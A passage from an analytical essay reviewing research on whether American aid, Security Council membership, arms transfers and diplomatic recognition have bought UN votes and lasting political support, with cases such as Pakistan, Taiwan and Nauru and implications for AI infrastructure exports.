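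To deal with selection, Dreher and colleagues used aid from the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which earlier research had found to follow need rather than UN voting. If a drought leads every donor to send more money, the rise in aid from these four countries helps identify the part of the American increase that responds to the drought rather than being a political favour. The researchers first predicted each country's American aid from what the four donors gave, then tested whether countries voted with the United States more often when their predicted aid was higher.

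With this correction, programme aid worth 1 per cent of a recipient's gross domestic product (GDP) raised voting coincidence by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.025 for budget support and 0.029 for untied grants. Heraty and Kilby count 7,137 recorded votes between January 1960 and September 2024, or about 110 a year, so an increase of 0.021 equals about 2.3 votes a year (0.021 × 110). The table converts the main estimates in the same way, using 12 important votes a year. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

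| American aid worth 1% of GDP | Extra matching votes a year, without the correction | Extra matching votes a year, with the correction | Extra matching important votes a year, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project aid | 0.3 | None detected | None detected |
| Programme aid | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| General budget support | 0.8 | 2.8* | 0.7* |
| Untied grants | None detected | 3.2 | 0.7* |

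One per cent of GDP is a lot of aid, $100 million for a country with a $10 billion economy. On the corrected estimate, each extra matching vote was associated with about $43 million of programme aid for that country, and each extra match on an important vote with about $150 million.

The corrected figures are much less certain than they look. The method works only if Dutch and Scandinavian aid predicts American aid reasonably well, but it barely predicted American programme aid and budget support. The estimates for important votes rest on somewhat better predictions. Incomplete American records on tying also weaken the result for untied grants, because the study counted aid as tied unless the United States had reported it as untied.

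The correction also more than tripled the estimate for programme aid, although removing favouritism towards friends should have shrunk it. Washington may have been directing money to countries that opposed it, which would hide some of the effect in a simple comparison. The increase could also be noise from the poor first-stage predictions. A second method, which follows changes within countries and allows for their past votes, gave only 0.4 votes a year for the same amount of programme aid. But this method assumes that aid does not respond to votes, so it does not solve the selection problem either. A cautious estimate would be between half a vote and two votes a year for each 1 per cent of GDP in aid.

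Dreher and colleagues repeated the analysis for the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies and found no comparable pattern. This is some evidence against the goodwill route. If public gratitude changed votes, French or Japanese aid should have changed some too. But the other donors had no law like the American one for tracking votes. The contrast is only suggestive, because for most of these donors a statistical test cast doubt on the use of Dutch and Scandinavian aid.

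### Separating agreement from fear

An average effect is weak evidence of why a particular country votes as it does. A country may vote with the United States because it agrees or because it fears losing aid. It may vote against the United States because it feels strongly about the issue or because it has noticed that Washington never punishes it for doing so.

Carter and Stone (2014) note in *Democracy and Multilateralism* that democratic members, including those in developing countries, backed the United States on 41 per cent of important votes, while non-democracies did so on 29 per cent. The democracies might share American values, or they might be under more pressure. Carter and Stone built a model to separate these two explanations.

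In the model, the recipient votes first, and then the United States decides whether to respond. It can punish opposition by cutting aid or reward support by increasing it. The recipient anticipates this when it votes, so Carter and Stone worked backwards from the American decision. They predicted how much aid each country would normally have received each year, and counted a punishment or reward only if the actual amount fell well outside the prediction. From these cases they estimated how likely the United States was to punish or reward different kinds of country. They then put those probabilities into the recipient's decision. With the value of unpunished opposition set at zero, the recipient tends to support the United States if

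q × (value of rewarded support) + (1 − q) × (value of unrewarded support) > p × (value of punished opposition)

Here q is the chance of a reward after supporting the United States, and p is the chance of punishment after opposing it. Both measure credibility. The value of punished opposition reflects how much an aid cut would hurt, and the value of unrewarded support reflects what the government thinks of the American position when no money is involved.

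Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values unrewarded support for the United States at −2 because its voters dislike that support, rewarded support at 3, and punished opposition at −20. The chance of a reward is 7 per cent, so support is worth 0.07 × 3 − 0.93 × 2 = −1.65. If the chance of punishment is 5 per cent, opposition is worth −1 and the government votes against the United States. If the chance of punishment rises to 16 per cent, opposition is worth −3.2 and the government votes with the United States, although its opinion of the resolution has not changed.

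Carter and Stone applied the model to 14,337 votes by 136 countries, using aid data from 1985 to 2001. They found that when the United States voted yes, most countries already agreed with it, and it relied more on punishing the few that did not. When it voted no, as it did on about three-quarters of important votes, it was usually isolated and relied more on rewards.

| Recipient's government | Chance of reward when the US votes no | Chance of siding with the US when it votes no | Chance of punishment when the US votes yes | Chance of siding with the US when it votes yes |
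|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly autocratic | 3% | 7% | 6% | 88% |
| Mixed | 7% | 13% | 10% | 96% |
| Democratic | 14% | 10% | 16% | 99% |

Democracies were more likely than other regimes to support the United States when opposing it carried the greatest risk of punishment. When Washington was isolated, they supported it slightly less often than mixed regimes, despite having a better chance of a reward. Carter and Stone conclude that shared values do not explain this pattern. They argue that threats against democracies were more credible because the autocracies that received American aid tended to be ones Washington needed for other reasons, such as regional stability, and was reluctant to cut off. Washington unexpectedly cut or raised Pakistan's aid in nine of its eleven years as a democracy, but in one of seven years under autocratic government.

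Every important resolution in the data passed comfortably, so the United States was paying to look less isolated, not to change the outcome. Its pressure worked best on resolutions that nearly everyone supported anyway, and worst on those where it opposed the majority and an extra vote would have mattered most.

Competition with another power seems to have weakened American threats as well. During the Cold War, the United States had a 2.6 per cent chance of punishing a typical recipient for an opposing vote and a 0.8 per cent chance of punishing an ally. After the Cold War, those chances rose to 6.3 and 6.8 per cent. The United States had been unwilling to antagonise its allies while the Soviet Union was competing for influence. It may be similarly reluctant to cut off a swing state's chips while China is offering an alternative.

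Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2019), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, object that the model is misspecified because it assumes that the listed characteristics, such as regime type and wealth, capture everything that influences both the recipient's vote and the American aid decision. But a coup or a negotiation over a military base could easily affect both. The model also leaves out aid that Washington pays in advance to win over an opponent, which could affect both too. If there are such hidden causes, their effects may appear in the model's estimates as a response to threats.

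When Chiou and colleagues allowed for hidden causes, almost none of the original effects remained statistically significant, and non-democracies appeared more sensitive to punishment and reward than democracies. However, their estimates don't show that hidden causes distorted the original results, because the correlations they looked for were close to zero, with margins of error so wide that the true correlations could be large or absent.

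Chiou and colleagues attribute most of the lost precision to a separate correction, which accounts for a country's characteristics being the same for every vote in a year. Counting each vote separately makes the data seem more informative than they are. Carter and Stone report that their main results hold when they keep only one randomly chosen vote per country each year. The objection from Chiou and colleagues comes from an unfinished paper and does not settle the matter, but it makes the claim about democracies much less secure than it appears in the original article.

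### Paying opponents, and paying indirectly

Chiou and colleagues also extended the data to 2014 and found that American aid often rose after a country had voted against the United States. *Aid for Vote?* (Woo and Chung, 2018) offers an explanation. A country that already agrees with a donor will probably vote with it even without aid, so a donor with no rival gains more votes by giving aid to opponents. If a rival is also offering aid, the donor has to give aid to its supporters too, or the rival may win them over. Woo and Chung find that the United States gave more aid to countries with unfavourable voting positions only after the Cold War, as this argument predicts.

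If donors give aid to countries that start out hostile, a simple comparison would make aid look less effective than it is. This may be one reason why correcting for selection increased the estimate for programme aid.

More is at stake in the Security Council, whose resolutions can be binding and need votes from nine of its fifteen members. For *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected data on 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposals between 1946 and 2015. They compared the votes of temporary members, who serve for two years, with American aid and with loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States has great influence. Only temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received more aid and larger loans than other countries.

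The United States paid politically close countries with direct aid and more distant ones with loans through the international lenders. The study's explanation is that American voters and legislators dislike giving money to unfriendly governments, and that an IMF loan makes the favour harder to see.

Since countries often take turns on the Council, the timing of membership is largely unrelated to aid. But members choose how to vote, and a member's votes may reflect the same political shift that brought it more money. The data also do not show whether the payment came before or after the vote. The study is therefore better evidence that money and votes were correlated than that the money caused the votes.

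### Does Chinese money work the same way?

Dreher and colleagues recount in their Security Council study that the United States promised to back a World Bank loan for China in return for Chinese support over the first Gulf War. They found no evidence that China used IMF loans to buy votes on the Council, which is unsurprising because the United States has much more influence over the IMF.

China's influence in the General Assembly is harder to detect than America's because China already votes with most developing countries on most resolutions. Aid can therefore do little to increase how often they vote together. An effect would be easier to see on the few questions that divide developing countries, such as criticism of a particular government's human rights record. Heraty and Kilby cite Brazys and Dukalskis (2017), who use votes on recurring resolutions to study how China induces governments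 to move towards its position.

The type of finance also matters. Much Chinese lending pays for projects that Chinese companies build, whereas the American aid that seemed to change votes gave governments money they could spend more freely. If the same pattern holds for China, its project loans should win fewer votes than their size suggests. But a loan could make a government dependent on Beijing, particularly if the government needs China's agreement to postpone repayment. General Assembly votes also may not be the favour China wants most.

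### The number of votes and the kind of aid

The estimates imply smaller effects at the amounts of aid that countries actually received. American programme aid averaged 0.22 per cent of GDP across the countries and years that Dreher and colleagues studied, including those that got none. At that average, even their larger, corrected estimate implies half an extra vote per country in a typical year (0.021 × 0.22 × 110). For important votes, it implies one extra vote every seven years. Some countries received far more than the average, so the effect on them could have been much larger. For most, aid changed a few votes but not their general foreign policy.

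The evidence for even this modest effect comes from flexible aid. In Dreher and colleagues' corrected estimates, project aid, loans and tied grants had no detectable effect on votes. AI exports mostly resemble these less flexible kinds of aid. A data centre is a specific project, and the American exports programme helps foreign buyers finance American products, often through loans and guarantees. Computing credits that a government could distribute among its ministries, universities and companies would be closer to budget support.

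## How long does bought support last?

A few extra votes a year might still be worth their price if they continued after the money stopped. Most research on aid and votes can't show whether they do, because it compares aid with votes in the same year or the next. Better evidence comes from arrangements with a known end, such as a country's term on the Security Council or a leader's time in office.

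### As long as the seat or the session

Temporary members of the Security Council leave after two years and cannot serve again immediately. Although a country may win its seat because of its politics, they don't affect when it leaves. Researchers can therefore see what happens to aid when a country's vote stops being useful, without having to ask whether the country caused its own departure.

In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the American aid developing countries received while they served on the UN Security Council with the aid they received at other times between 1946 and 2001. After controlling for worldwide changes in aid and regional trends, they found that a seat raised American economic and military aid by 59 per cent, or about $16 million a year for a typical member.

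The increase depended heavily on events. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members' aid rose by nearly 170 per cent, or about $45 million, in the third of years with the most mentions, but showed no detectable increase in the third with the fewest. Countries start campaigning for seats years ahead and cannot know when a war will make their votes valuable, so a general rise in their standing is unlikely to explain the extra aid.

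The same study tracked aid from the year before a country's election to the second year after its term. The table shows the study's logarithmic estimates as percentages of the aid the country would otherwise have received.

| Year | Change in American aid |
|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the Council | +55% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% |
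| First year after the term | +22% |
| Second year after the term | +16% |

Kuziemko and Werker conclude that aid essentially returns to its earlier level within two years, but the individual figures are less exact. For the first year after the term, the margin of error runs from about 40 per cent below the normal level to about 150 per cent above it. A comparison of longer periods is more reliable. Aid was 73 per cent above normal in the election year and the two years of service together, but only 5 per cent above in the three years before and the three years after, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

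Other donors and lenders also favour Council members. *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council* (Vreeland and Dreher) reports that members receive more aid from Japan and Germany as well as from the United States. *Development Aid and International Politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that they received more World Bank projects but not larger loans. *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher) reports that members were more likely to get an IMF programme and faced fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger. A project or lending programme can run for several years, so a country may still be drawing on it after leaving the Council.

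*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021), the published version of their Security Council study, describes two members that received extra money through different channels. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when the country joined the Council in 1975. Bangladesh served in 1979 and 1980, and its American aid fell in the first year. But IMF commitments rose from zero to $85 million in 1979 and up to $400 million in 1980, while World Bank money rose from $156 million in 1978 to $417 million in 1980. Both countries' increases coincided with their terms, though the lenders may have had unrelated reasons for helping Bangladesh.

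These figures measure what suppliers pay for, so they are only indirect evidence of how long support lasts. Once a country leaves the Council, it no longer votes there, and nobody can observe whether it would have kept voting with Washington. Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether aid changed votes even during a member's term. They point out that no one can know how a member would have voted without the aid, and that governments seldom propose resolutions they expect to lose. In early 2003, diplomats promised several temporary members "rich rewards" for supporting a second resolution on Iraq, but it never came to a vote.

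The value of these votes is also unusually short-lived. Vreeland and Dreher counted 1,517 resolutions that passed between 1966 and 2006, with an average of 14.3 votes in favour when nine would have been enough. Only three passed with exactly nine, so the United States was mostly buying the appearance of broad backing. Such backing can help a government at home. Research that Dreher and colleagues cite found that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. But a government needs new backing for each crisis.

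The United States ends the extra aid when a country's two-year Council term is over, which suggests that it does not expect the aid to win much support afterwards. Former members still vote in the General Assembly, and some will return to the Council later, so American officials would have a reason to keep some of the increase in place if they thought that aid built lasting support.

Vreeland and Dreher's explanation of why these trades happen also implies that the support will not last. Governments of poor countries often have no developed position on a distant conflict and care much more about aid. Such a government gives up little by voting as a donor wants, but it also has no conviction that would keep it on the donor's side the next time.

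If governments sell votes one at a time, some should change their vote on the same resolution repeatedly. Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, looked for this in 154 resolutions that returned to the General Assembly under the same title between 1999 and 2010. They counted 19,698 changes of vote. Nearly half were repeat changes, meaning that the country had already changed its vote on that resolution at least once. The Gambia changed its vote 361 times, and 236 of these were repeat changes. China changed its vote 28 times, with only three repeat changes.

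Countries that depended on aid were less likely than others to change their vote just once, but more likely to change it repeatedly. Countries that received aid worth about 10 per cent of GDP were about 8 per cent more likely to change their vote repeatedly than countries that received none. At 30 per cent of GDP, the difference was about 25 per cent. Brazys and Panke suggest that recipients may ask for payment each session and return to their old vote if it does not arrive, or that they may move between donors that want different things.

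Absences may explain part of the pattern. The study treats an absence as a position, so a country that votes yes, misses a session and votes yes again is recorded as changing its vote twice. The second change counts as a repeat, although the government never changed its mind. Absences made up 12 per cent of all voting opportunities, and one diplomat told the researchers that staff sometimes missed votes because they could not be in two places at once. Brazys and Panke controlled for income and population, but these are imperfect substitutes for the size of a country's mission in New York. They also did not test whether a country's aid had risen before it changed its vote, or whether the change favoured the donor.

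Their results are therefore consistent with repeated payment but do not prove it. Wang's estimates, in which the effect of an increase in aid soon faded, also support that explanation.

### As long as the government stays

A new leader can end a political understanding even if the supplier is still willing to provide the benefits. Researchers distinguish between a change of leader and a change of *support coalition*, the groups that keep a leader in power. In a democracy, the coalition changes when another party takes over. In an autocracy, it changes when power passes to a different ruling group, but not when one member of a royal family or military junta succeeds another. About half of all leadership changes also change the coalition.

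Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) linked leadership turnover to changes in how countries vote at the United Nations. Other studies reviewed in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) found that new leaders are more likely to leave alliances and change trading partners. These effects tend to be strongest where the support coalition changes and in countries that are not democracies.

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) attributes the difference between regimes to how leaders reach office and make policy. A democratic leader has to win over a broad electorate and then get policies past other institutions, and so has less reason and less opportunity to change policy abruptly. The evidence covers alliances, trade, United Nations votes and sanctions across leadership changes from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*.

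The leader who can give a supplier support fastest may also give the least durable support. An autocrat can change a country's foreign policy without consulting a parliament, but a rival who overthrows him can change it again the same way. This risk is smaller where power passes within one family, as in the Gulf monarchies that have sought American chips.

A new government may also move towards the supplier, and researchers disagree about which direction is more common. Brazys and Panke cite one study that found new rulers more likely to support American positions in the General Assembly and another that found the opposite. In their own data, a change of regime did not make countries change their votes more often, and may have made them do so less. A coup or revolution can leave a foreign ministry with too little time to reconsider its position on dozens of resolutions. The evidence that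 turnover alters foreign policy is fairly broad, but the effect researchers find on United Nations votes depends on how they define turnover and a change in voting.

None of this isolates support that a supplier has bought. New leaders also change foreign policy in countries that receive no aid, so a shift after an election does not show that an earlier deal failed. A useful test would compare countries that depended heavily on a supplier with similar countries that did not, after the same kind of political change. *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency* notes that many scholars expect pressures from abroad, including economic dependence, to outweigh a change of leader, although studies have tended to focus on domestic constraints such as regime type. If those scholars are right, a supplier that controls something hard to replace should lose less support after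 an election than one that had only a friendly president.

### Purchases that outlast a leader

Arms sales offer a partial test, because governments regulate them closely and new leaders often change the alliances that accompany these sales. Mehrl expected orders from existing suppliers to fall after a leader left office, because suppliers would know less about how the new leader intended to use the weapons and might see the country's foreign policy moving away from their own.

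Mehrl tested this with orders for major conventional weapons between 1950 and 2022. Mehrl paired each recipient with the countries it had ordered weapons from in a recent five-year period, then checked whether it placed at least one new order with the same supplier in the year after a change of leader. The fullest model controlled for permanent features of each pair, worldwide changes from year to year, and factors such as wealth, military spending, armed conflict and defence alliances. Orders are a better measure than deliveries here because a delivery may fulfil a contract that the previous leader signed years earlier.

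Orders did not fall meaningfully. A change of leader had no statistically significant effect in any of the four main models. A change of support coalition reduced the chance of an order by 1.5 percentage points in the fullest model, which Mehrl calls negligible, and had no significant effect in the other three. The effect was no stronger in autocracies, even those where one person held the most power. The few estimates that barely reached statistical significance came from countries outside those groups. Mehrl found similar results for each recipient's three largest suppliers and for its single largest one.

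Myanmar shows how an average close to zero can hide differences between suppliers. It had ordered weapons from 11 countries in the five years before the military took power in February 2021. Russia and China continued to supply the junta. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had supplied Myanmar before the coup but do not appear in later records of transfers to the junta.

Mehrl suggests, but did not test, that suppliers keep selling because they want to rebuild their influence with the new leader. If so, the supplier is the one working to preserve the relationship, and the new leader may be able to ask for something in return. The study also measures only whether an order took place, so a new leader who bought half as much as the last one would look equally loyal.

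A country's purchases from a supplier can evidently outlast its political support for that supplier. The research on turnover found changes in alliances and United Nations votes, while Mehrl found almost no change in the choice of arms supplier. These results come from different samples and methods, so they do not prove that the same governments kept buying while changing their votes. They do fit the argument that firms and officials with a stake in a supply relationship will defend it more readily than they defend the supplier's foreign policy. An American AI contract might well survive an election in the recipient country, but that would be little guide to how the new government would vote at the United Nations. Long supply relationships can also end, as when Egypt switched from Soviet to American arms in the 1970s.

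### Support that a rival can end

Diplomatic recognition is a clearer test of what happens when a rival makes a better offer, because a government can have formal relations with Beijing or Taipei but not both. Nauru, a Pacific island country of roughly 12,000 people, switched from Taipei to Beijing in 2002, back to Taipei in 2005 and to Beijing again in 2024.

Nauru's first switch of recognition, from Taipei to Beijing, lasted three years, and its second, back to Taipei, lasted nearly nineteen. That second relationship survived several changes of government in Nauru but ended in 2024, while Taipei still wanted to keep it. A long record is therefore weak evidence of attachment unless we know what the rival was offering during that time. It is also hard to tell from the dates alone whether money, a new leader or a belief that Beijing would eventually prevail decided each switch.

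Nauru is also an extreme case. Most countries that switched recognition to Beijing have stayed there, so a study of only repeat switchers would exaggerate how easily governments change recognition. A government that switches loses its old partner's aid and has to open a new embassy, but little else. Replacing a national data centre and retraining its staff would be much more expensive, so a recipient of AI infrastructure would probably need a larger offer before it leaves.

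### Does goodwill last longer?

Favourable public opinion could outlast both a payment and a president's time in office. In 2014 Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood reported that American HIV programmes had substantially improved opinions of the United States in recipient countries. Aid might go to countries where the United States was already popular, so they used the severity of each country's epidemic, which also influenced funding, to help predict how much aid it received. This works only if the epidemic did not affect opinions of the United States in any other way.

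Aid does not always increase support for the country that provides it. In a 2022 study of 38 African countries, Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler found that American aid appeared to increase support for the United States among the people it reached, while Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it. The visible service a programme provides, and its quality, may matter more to the public than how much the supplier spends.

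Both studies measured what people thought, and neither showed that their governments changed policy as a result. Public opinion may not easily influence policy, because General Assembly votes attract little public attention in most countries, so a government can ignore a favourable public without losing an election. Officials are not always grateful for aid, either. One diplomat from a donor told Brazys and Panke that recipients often regard development aid as "possibly overdue" and smaller than what rich countries owe them.

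Researchers can use the American aid cuts of 2025 to study how long goodwill lasts after a programme ends. The cuts followed mainly from a decision in Washington about foreign aid as a whole, not from quarrels with individual recipients, so the countries that lost aid are less likely to be those already falling out with the United States. Researchers can compare countries that lost a large share of their health funding with similar countries that lost little, using surveys from before and after the cuts. If opinion of the United States stays high in the first group for several years, goodwill has outlasted the aid that created it. If the governments of those countries still move away from Washington in votes on recurring resolutions, they were responding to the money and not to public opinion.

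## Have arms supplies given sellers influence over buyers?

When a supplier stops selling arms, the buyer may soon be unable to use weapons it already owns, because nobody else makes the right parts or ammunition. A country that loses aid has less money to spend, but it keeps the roads and schools it built with earlier grants. If dependence on a supplier can change a country's foreign policy, the effect should therefore be visible in the arms trade.

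### Why arms are a strong test

Buyers of advanced weapons have few sellers to choose from. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) counts 66 countries that exported major arms, such as aircraft, warships and missile systems, between 2021 and 2025, and 162 that imported them. The five largest exporters supplied 70 per cent of the total, and the United States alone supplied 42 per cent. The choice is narrower still for the most complex systems, such as modern fighter jets, which only a few countries can build.

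A fighter jet can stay in service for thirty years or more, and it needs spare parts, munitions and trained crews throughout. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) quotes a Lockheed Martin vice president as saying that anyone who buys an aeroplane also buys "a supplier and a supply line". Each later delivery gives the supplier's government another chance to ask for something in return.

Switching arms suppliers is expensive. According to the Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), the buyer needs new training, workshops and supply chains, and its new weapons may not work with its old ones. The old supplier may also stop servicing the equipment the buyer keeps. These problems matter most to a country that faces a serious military threat, makes few weapons itself and relies on one supplier's loans or grants.

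Even so, arms don't give a supplier complete control. Once a jet has arrived, the buyer can fly it where it likes, and the supplier can only withhold future supplies. Arms sales also offer little influence over countries that buy few weapons, though each of these countries has a vote in the UN General Assembly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the United States to sell far fewer arms, counts as many as 112 countries that bought less than $100 million worth of American arms between 2002 and 2016.

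### How often American requests succeeded

Sislin (*Arms as Influence*, 1994) collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to make a recipient do what it wanted. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure, then tested sixteen conditions that might explain the difference. According to the Cato Institute, 80 of the attempts (42 per cent) succeeded.

This success rate covers only the immediate result, not how long the influence lasted. A government that granted a request and went back on it two years later would still count as a success. Because the outcome is recorded as yes or no, a minor favour also counts as much as a major change of policy.

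The Cato Institute objects that in 30 of the 80 successes the United States was simply buying something. The United States exchanged arms for access to military bases in 20 cases and to raw materials in five, and in another five it encouraged countries to buy more American weapons. Without these cases, the success rate falls to 31 per cent. That figure may be too low, because the calculation, (80 − 30) ÷ (191 − 30), removes only successful deals, while any failed attempts to get a base or an arms order are still counted as failures. It also seems odd to exclude bases from a measure of influence, since a base is one of the most valuable things a government can give a foreign power.

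Sislin found that attempts to influence recipients succeeded more often when the United States offered promises or rewards, when it wanted a change in foreign policy, and when the recipient had a civilian government. Attempts also succeeded more often when the United States supplied a large share of the recipient's arms, as the dependence argument predicts. The success of rewards is harder to interpret, because officials may offer them when the two sides are already close to agreement and use threats in disputes they expect to lose.

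Attempts also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was more powerful relative to other countries. The Cato Institute expects American leverage to keep weakening, partly because it thought the US share of the arms market was declining. But George and colleagues show that it rose from 36 per cent in 2016–20 to 42 per cent in 2021–25, so this part of the argument is out of date.

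The 42 per cent also doesn't measure how much difference arms made, because some governments would have agreed without them. Others may have done what Washington wanted before it asked, to avoid a quarrel, and these cases would not appear in a list of attempts. American pressure can be strong. When the United States objected to Israeli arms exports to China, an Israeli official quoted by the Cato Institute said that Israel would have "no choice but to comply" if the Americans extended the demand to other countries.

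The kind of weapon may matter too. In a master's thesis, *Do Arms Have Influence?*, Sadykova (2016) compared the military capabilities of American arms deliveries with how cooperative the recipients were. Delivering more aircraft, or aircraft with longer range, was associated with more cooperation, especially for transport aircraft, but the pattern did not hold for every category of weapon. The result could reflect how much support aircraft need from the supplier, though that would not explain why the association was stronger for transport planes than for sophisticated attack aircraft.

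### More military aid, less cooperation

In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011) used event data from 1990 to 2004 to measure each government's overall cooperation with the United States, then compared this with the military aid it received. They tested three models of how the aid might affect cooperation.

| Model | Reasoning | Expected effect of more aid |
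|---|---|---|
| Arms for Influence | Recipients cooperate to keep the aid coming | More cooperation |
| Lonely Superpower | Leaders defy the United States to avoid looking like its puppets | Less cooperation |
| Reverse Leverage | The United States gives most to countries it needs, and they can afford to refuse | Less cooperation |

Sullivan finds in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* that, with limited exceptions, more U.S. military aid led to less cooperation with the United States. Governments that received aid were also less cooperative than those that received none. Some recipients became more cooperative as their aid increased, but formal U.S. allies were less likely to do so.

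The Lonely Superpower and Reverse Leverage models both predict this result, but they differ on how the United States would respond. If American officials were free to punish defiance, they should have cut aid when cooperation fell. Instead, they often increased it, and they tended to reduce aid to countries that had become more helpful. Sullivan therefore considers the evidence largely consistent with Reverse Leverage.

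Selection could produce a similar pattern if Washington sends more aid to governments that are about to become less cooperative. Sullivan, Tessman and Li controlled for how similar each country's preferences already were to America's. They also used models that estimate how aid and cooperation affect each other and account for which countries receive aid at all. These methods help, but they rely on assumptions about which factors affect only aid or only cooperation. The reason for the negative relationship is still disputed. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) calls it a puzzle and offers a new explanation, that counterterrorism aid works as insurance.

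Sislin's results are compatible with these findings, because a government can grant a specific request while becoming less cooperative overall. Suppose a government lets American aircraft use an airfield, which an event scale scores at +6. The decision is unpopular, so over the next year ministers denounce American policy in eight speeches, each scored at −1. Sislin would count one success, while the event data would show a net loss of 2 points.

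Most of Sislin's cases are arms transfers during the Cold War, while Sullivan, Tessman and Li studied military aid mainly from after the Cold War. Sislin compared successful attempts at influence with failed ones, but didn't compare countries that received arms with countries that didn't. A supplier could therefore have a fair chance of getting a specific thing it asks for even if the recipient's behavior doesn't improve overall.

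### Pakistan, before and after it had alternatives

Paul (1992), in *Influence through Arms Transfers*, makes a related distinction. A supplier has *decisional influence*, which is close to compliance, if the recipient changes a particular policy in line with wishes the supplier expressed before or during the delivery. It has *structural influence*, which is closer to alignment, if a long supply relationship leads the recipient to take the supplier's side consistently.

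Paul sees clear structural influence in the 1950s and early 1960s, when Pakistan depended heavily on American weapons. Pakistan gave the United States base rights and treaty commitments, voted with it at the United Nations, and declined to support Algeria's war of independence or Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal. But arms were not Pakistan's only reason to align, since it also wanted American support for its claim to Kashmir. This degree of alignment lasted only about a decade.

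Pakistan's bargaining position improved after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, because the United States needed it as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. The Carter administration had ended aid to Pakistan that April because of its nuclear programme. It had also offered fifty F-5E fighters if Pakistan opened its uranium enrichment plant to international inspection, and Pakistan had refused. After the invasion, President Zia ul-Haq dismissed President Carter's offer of $400 million in aid as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion. Pakistan also obtained F-16s instead of a less advanced fighter, and the F-16s came with better electronic defences and missiles than the United States had first proposed.

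Pakistan passed on the weapons, at the risk of Soviet retaliation, but largely resisted American requests for bases. It made even fewer concessions on its nuclear programme. In 1984 President Reagan asked Zia to keep uranium enrichment to 5 per cent, enough for civilian use. Pakistan reportedly went on to produce weapons-grade uranium, which American intelligence confirmed. Reagan still offered another $4.02 billion in 1986. Congress required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the certifications continued while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan.

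In October 1990, after those troops had left, President Bush refused to certify and suspended about $600 million in aid. Pakistan responded by admitting its nuclear capability and proposing regional talks, but it kept the programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Under the bargaining condition, the American threat had been weak for most of the 1980s because Pakistan could expect to keep its arms whatever it did. By the time the United States carried out the threat, Pakistan already had the capability the threat was meant to prevent. Even an earlier cut-off might not have worked, because Pakistan wanted the bomb against India, which it saw as a threat to its survival.

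### How allies turn loyalty into more weapons

Pakistan's leverage in the 1980s came mainly from its location. Taiwan had little to offer the United States in the 1970s, when American leaders were trying to improve relations with China, yet it kept receiving weapons. Spindel attributes this to what she calls *loyalty coercion*, in which a junior partner complains that its powerful ally is mistreating it and the ally supplies more arms to prove that it is still reliable.

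A weaker ally's complaint about its treatment works only if the stronger country believes that its other allies are watching and will draw conclusions about how they would be treated. The complaint is also more likely to succeed if the weaker ally has a good record, which makes it more believable. Taiwan, for example, had opposed communism and offered the use of its bases during the Vietnam War. As the United States drew closer to Beijing, Taiwanese officials told American diplomats that its actions "could not be reconciled with the requirements of alliance and friendship". Taiwan had been asking for a year and a half to build F-5E fighters, and in December 1972 the United States agreed. Arms sales continued after Washington switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979. They were $139 million in 1977 and $209 million in 1980.

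American documents support Spindel's account. Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, said that the United States did not need Taiwan and that he worried about how an abrupt reversal would look to other friendly countries. But Taiwan also had strong supporters in Congress, and the United States, which was about to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, had good reason to leave it able to defend itself. The documents show that reputation mattered to American officials, but they do not show that Taiwan would have lost its weapons if it had complained less.

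Pakistan tried similar appeals in the 1950s and 1960s with less success. Spindel argues that its overtures to China undermined its claim to be loyal. Its threats to move closer to China also failed, and the United States imposed an arms embargo after Pakistan's 1965 war with India. Fifteen years later, Pakistan could reject Carter's first offer and get a much larger one because the war in Afghanistan had made its location far more valuable to Washington.

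If Spindel is right, loyalty coercion makes the selection problem worse, because partners that are already loyal can extract more weapons.

### The fear that a rival will sell instead

American officials often argue that the United States should not withhold arms, because "if we don't sell them, someone else will". On this view, a refusal loses the sale and drives the buyer towards China or Russia. The United States still uses arms sales as a foreign policy tool. In February 2026 President Trump signed an order establishing an "America First Arms Transfer Strategy", which, according to the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, makes arms sales part of his National Security Strategy.

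Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that the United States doesn't use the leverage it has because it fears partners will turn to a rival. Washington therefore avoids attaching conditions to military aid, even though conditional aid tends to work best. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, adds that joint training and shared equipment give the American military its own stake in the recipient's success, which the recipient can use to ask for more. Sislin's results partly support Miller, since many successful attempts to gain influence involved promises or rewards. But Sislin studied only such attempts, so the results can't show how well aid would have worked without conditions.

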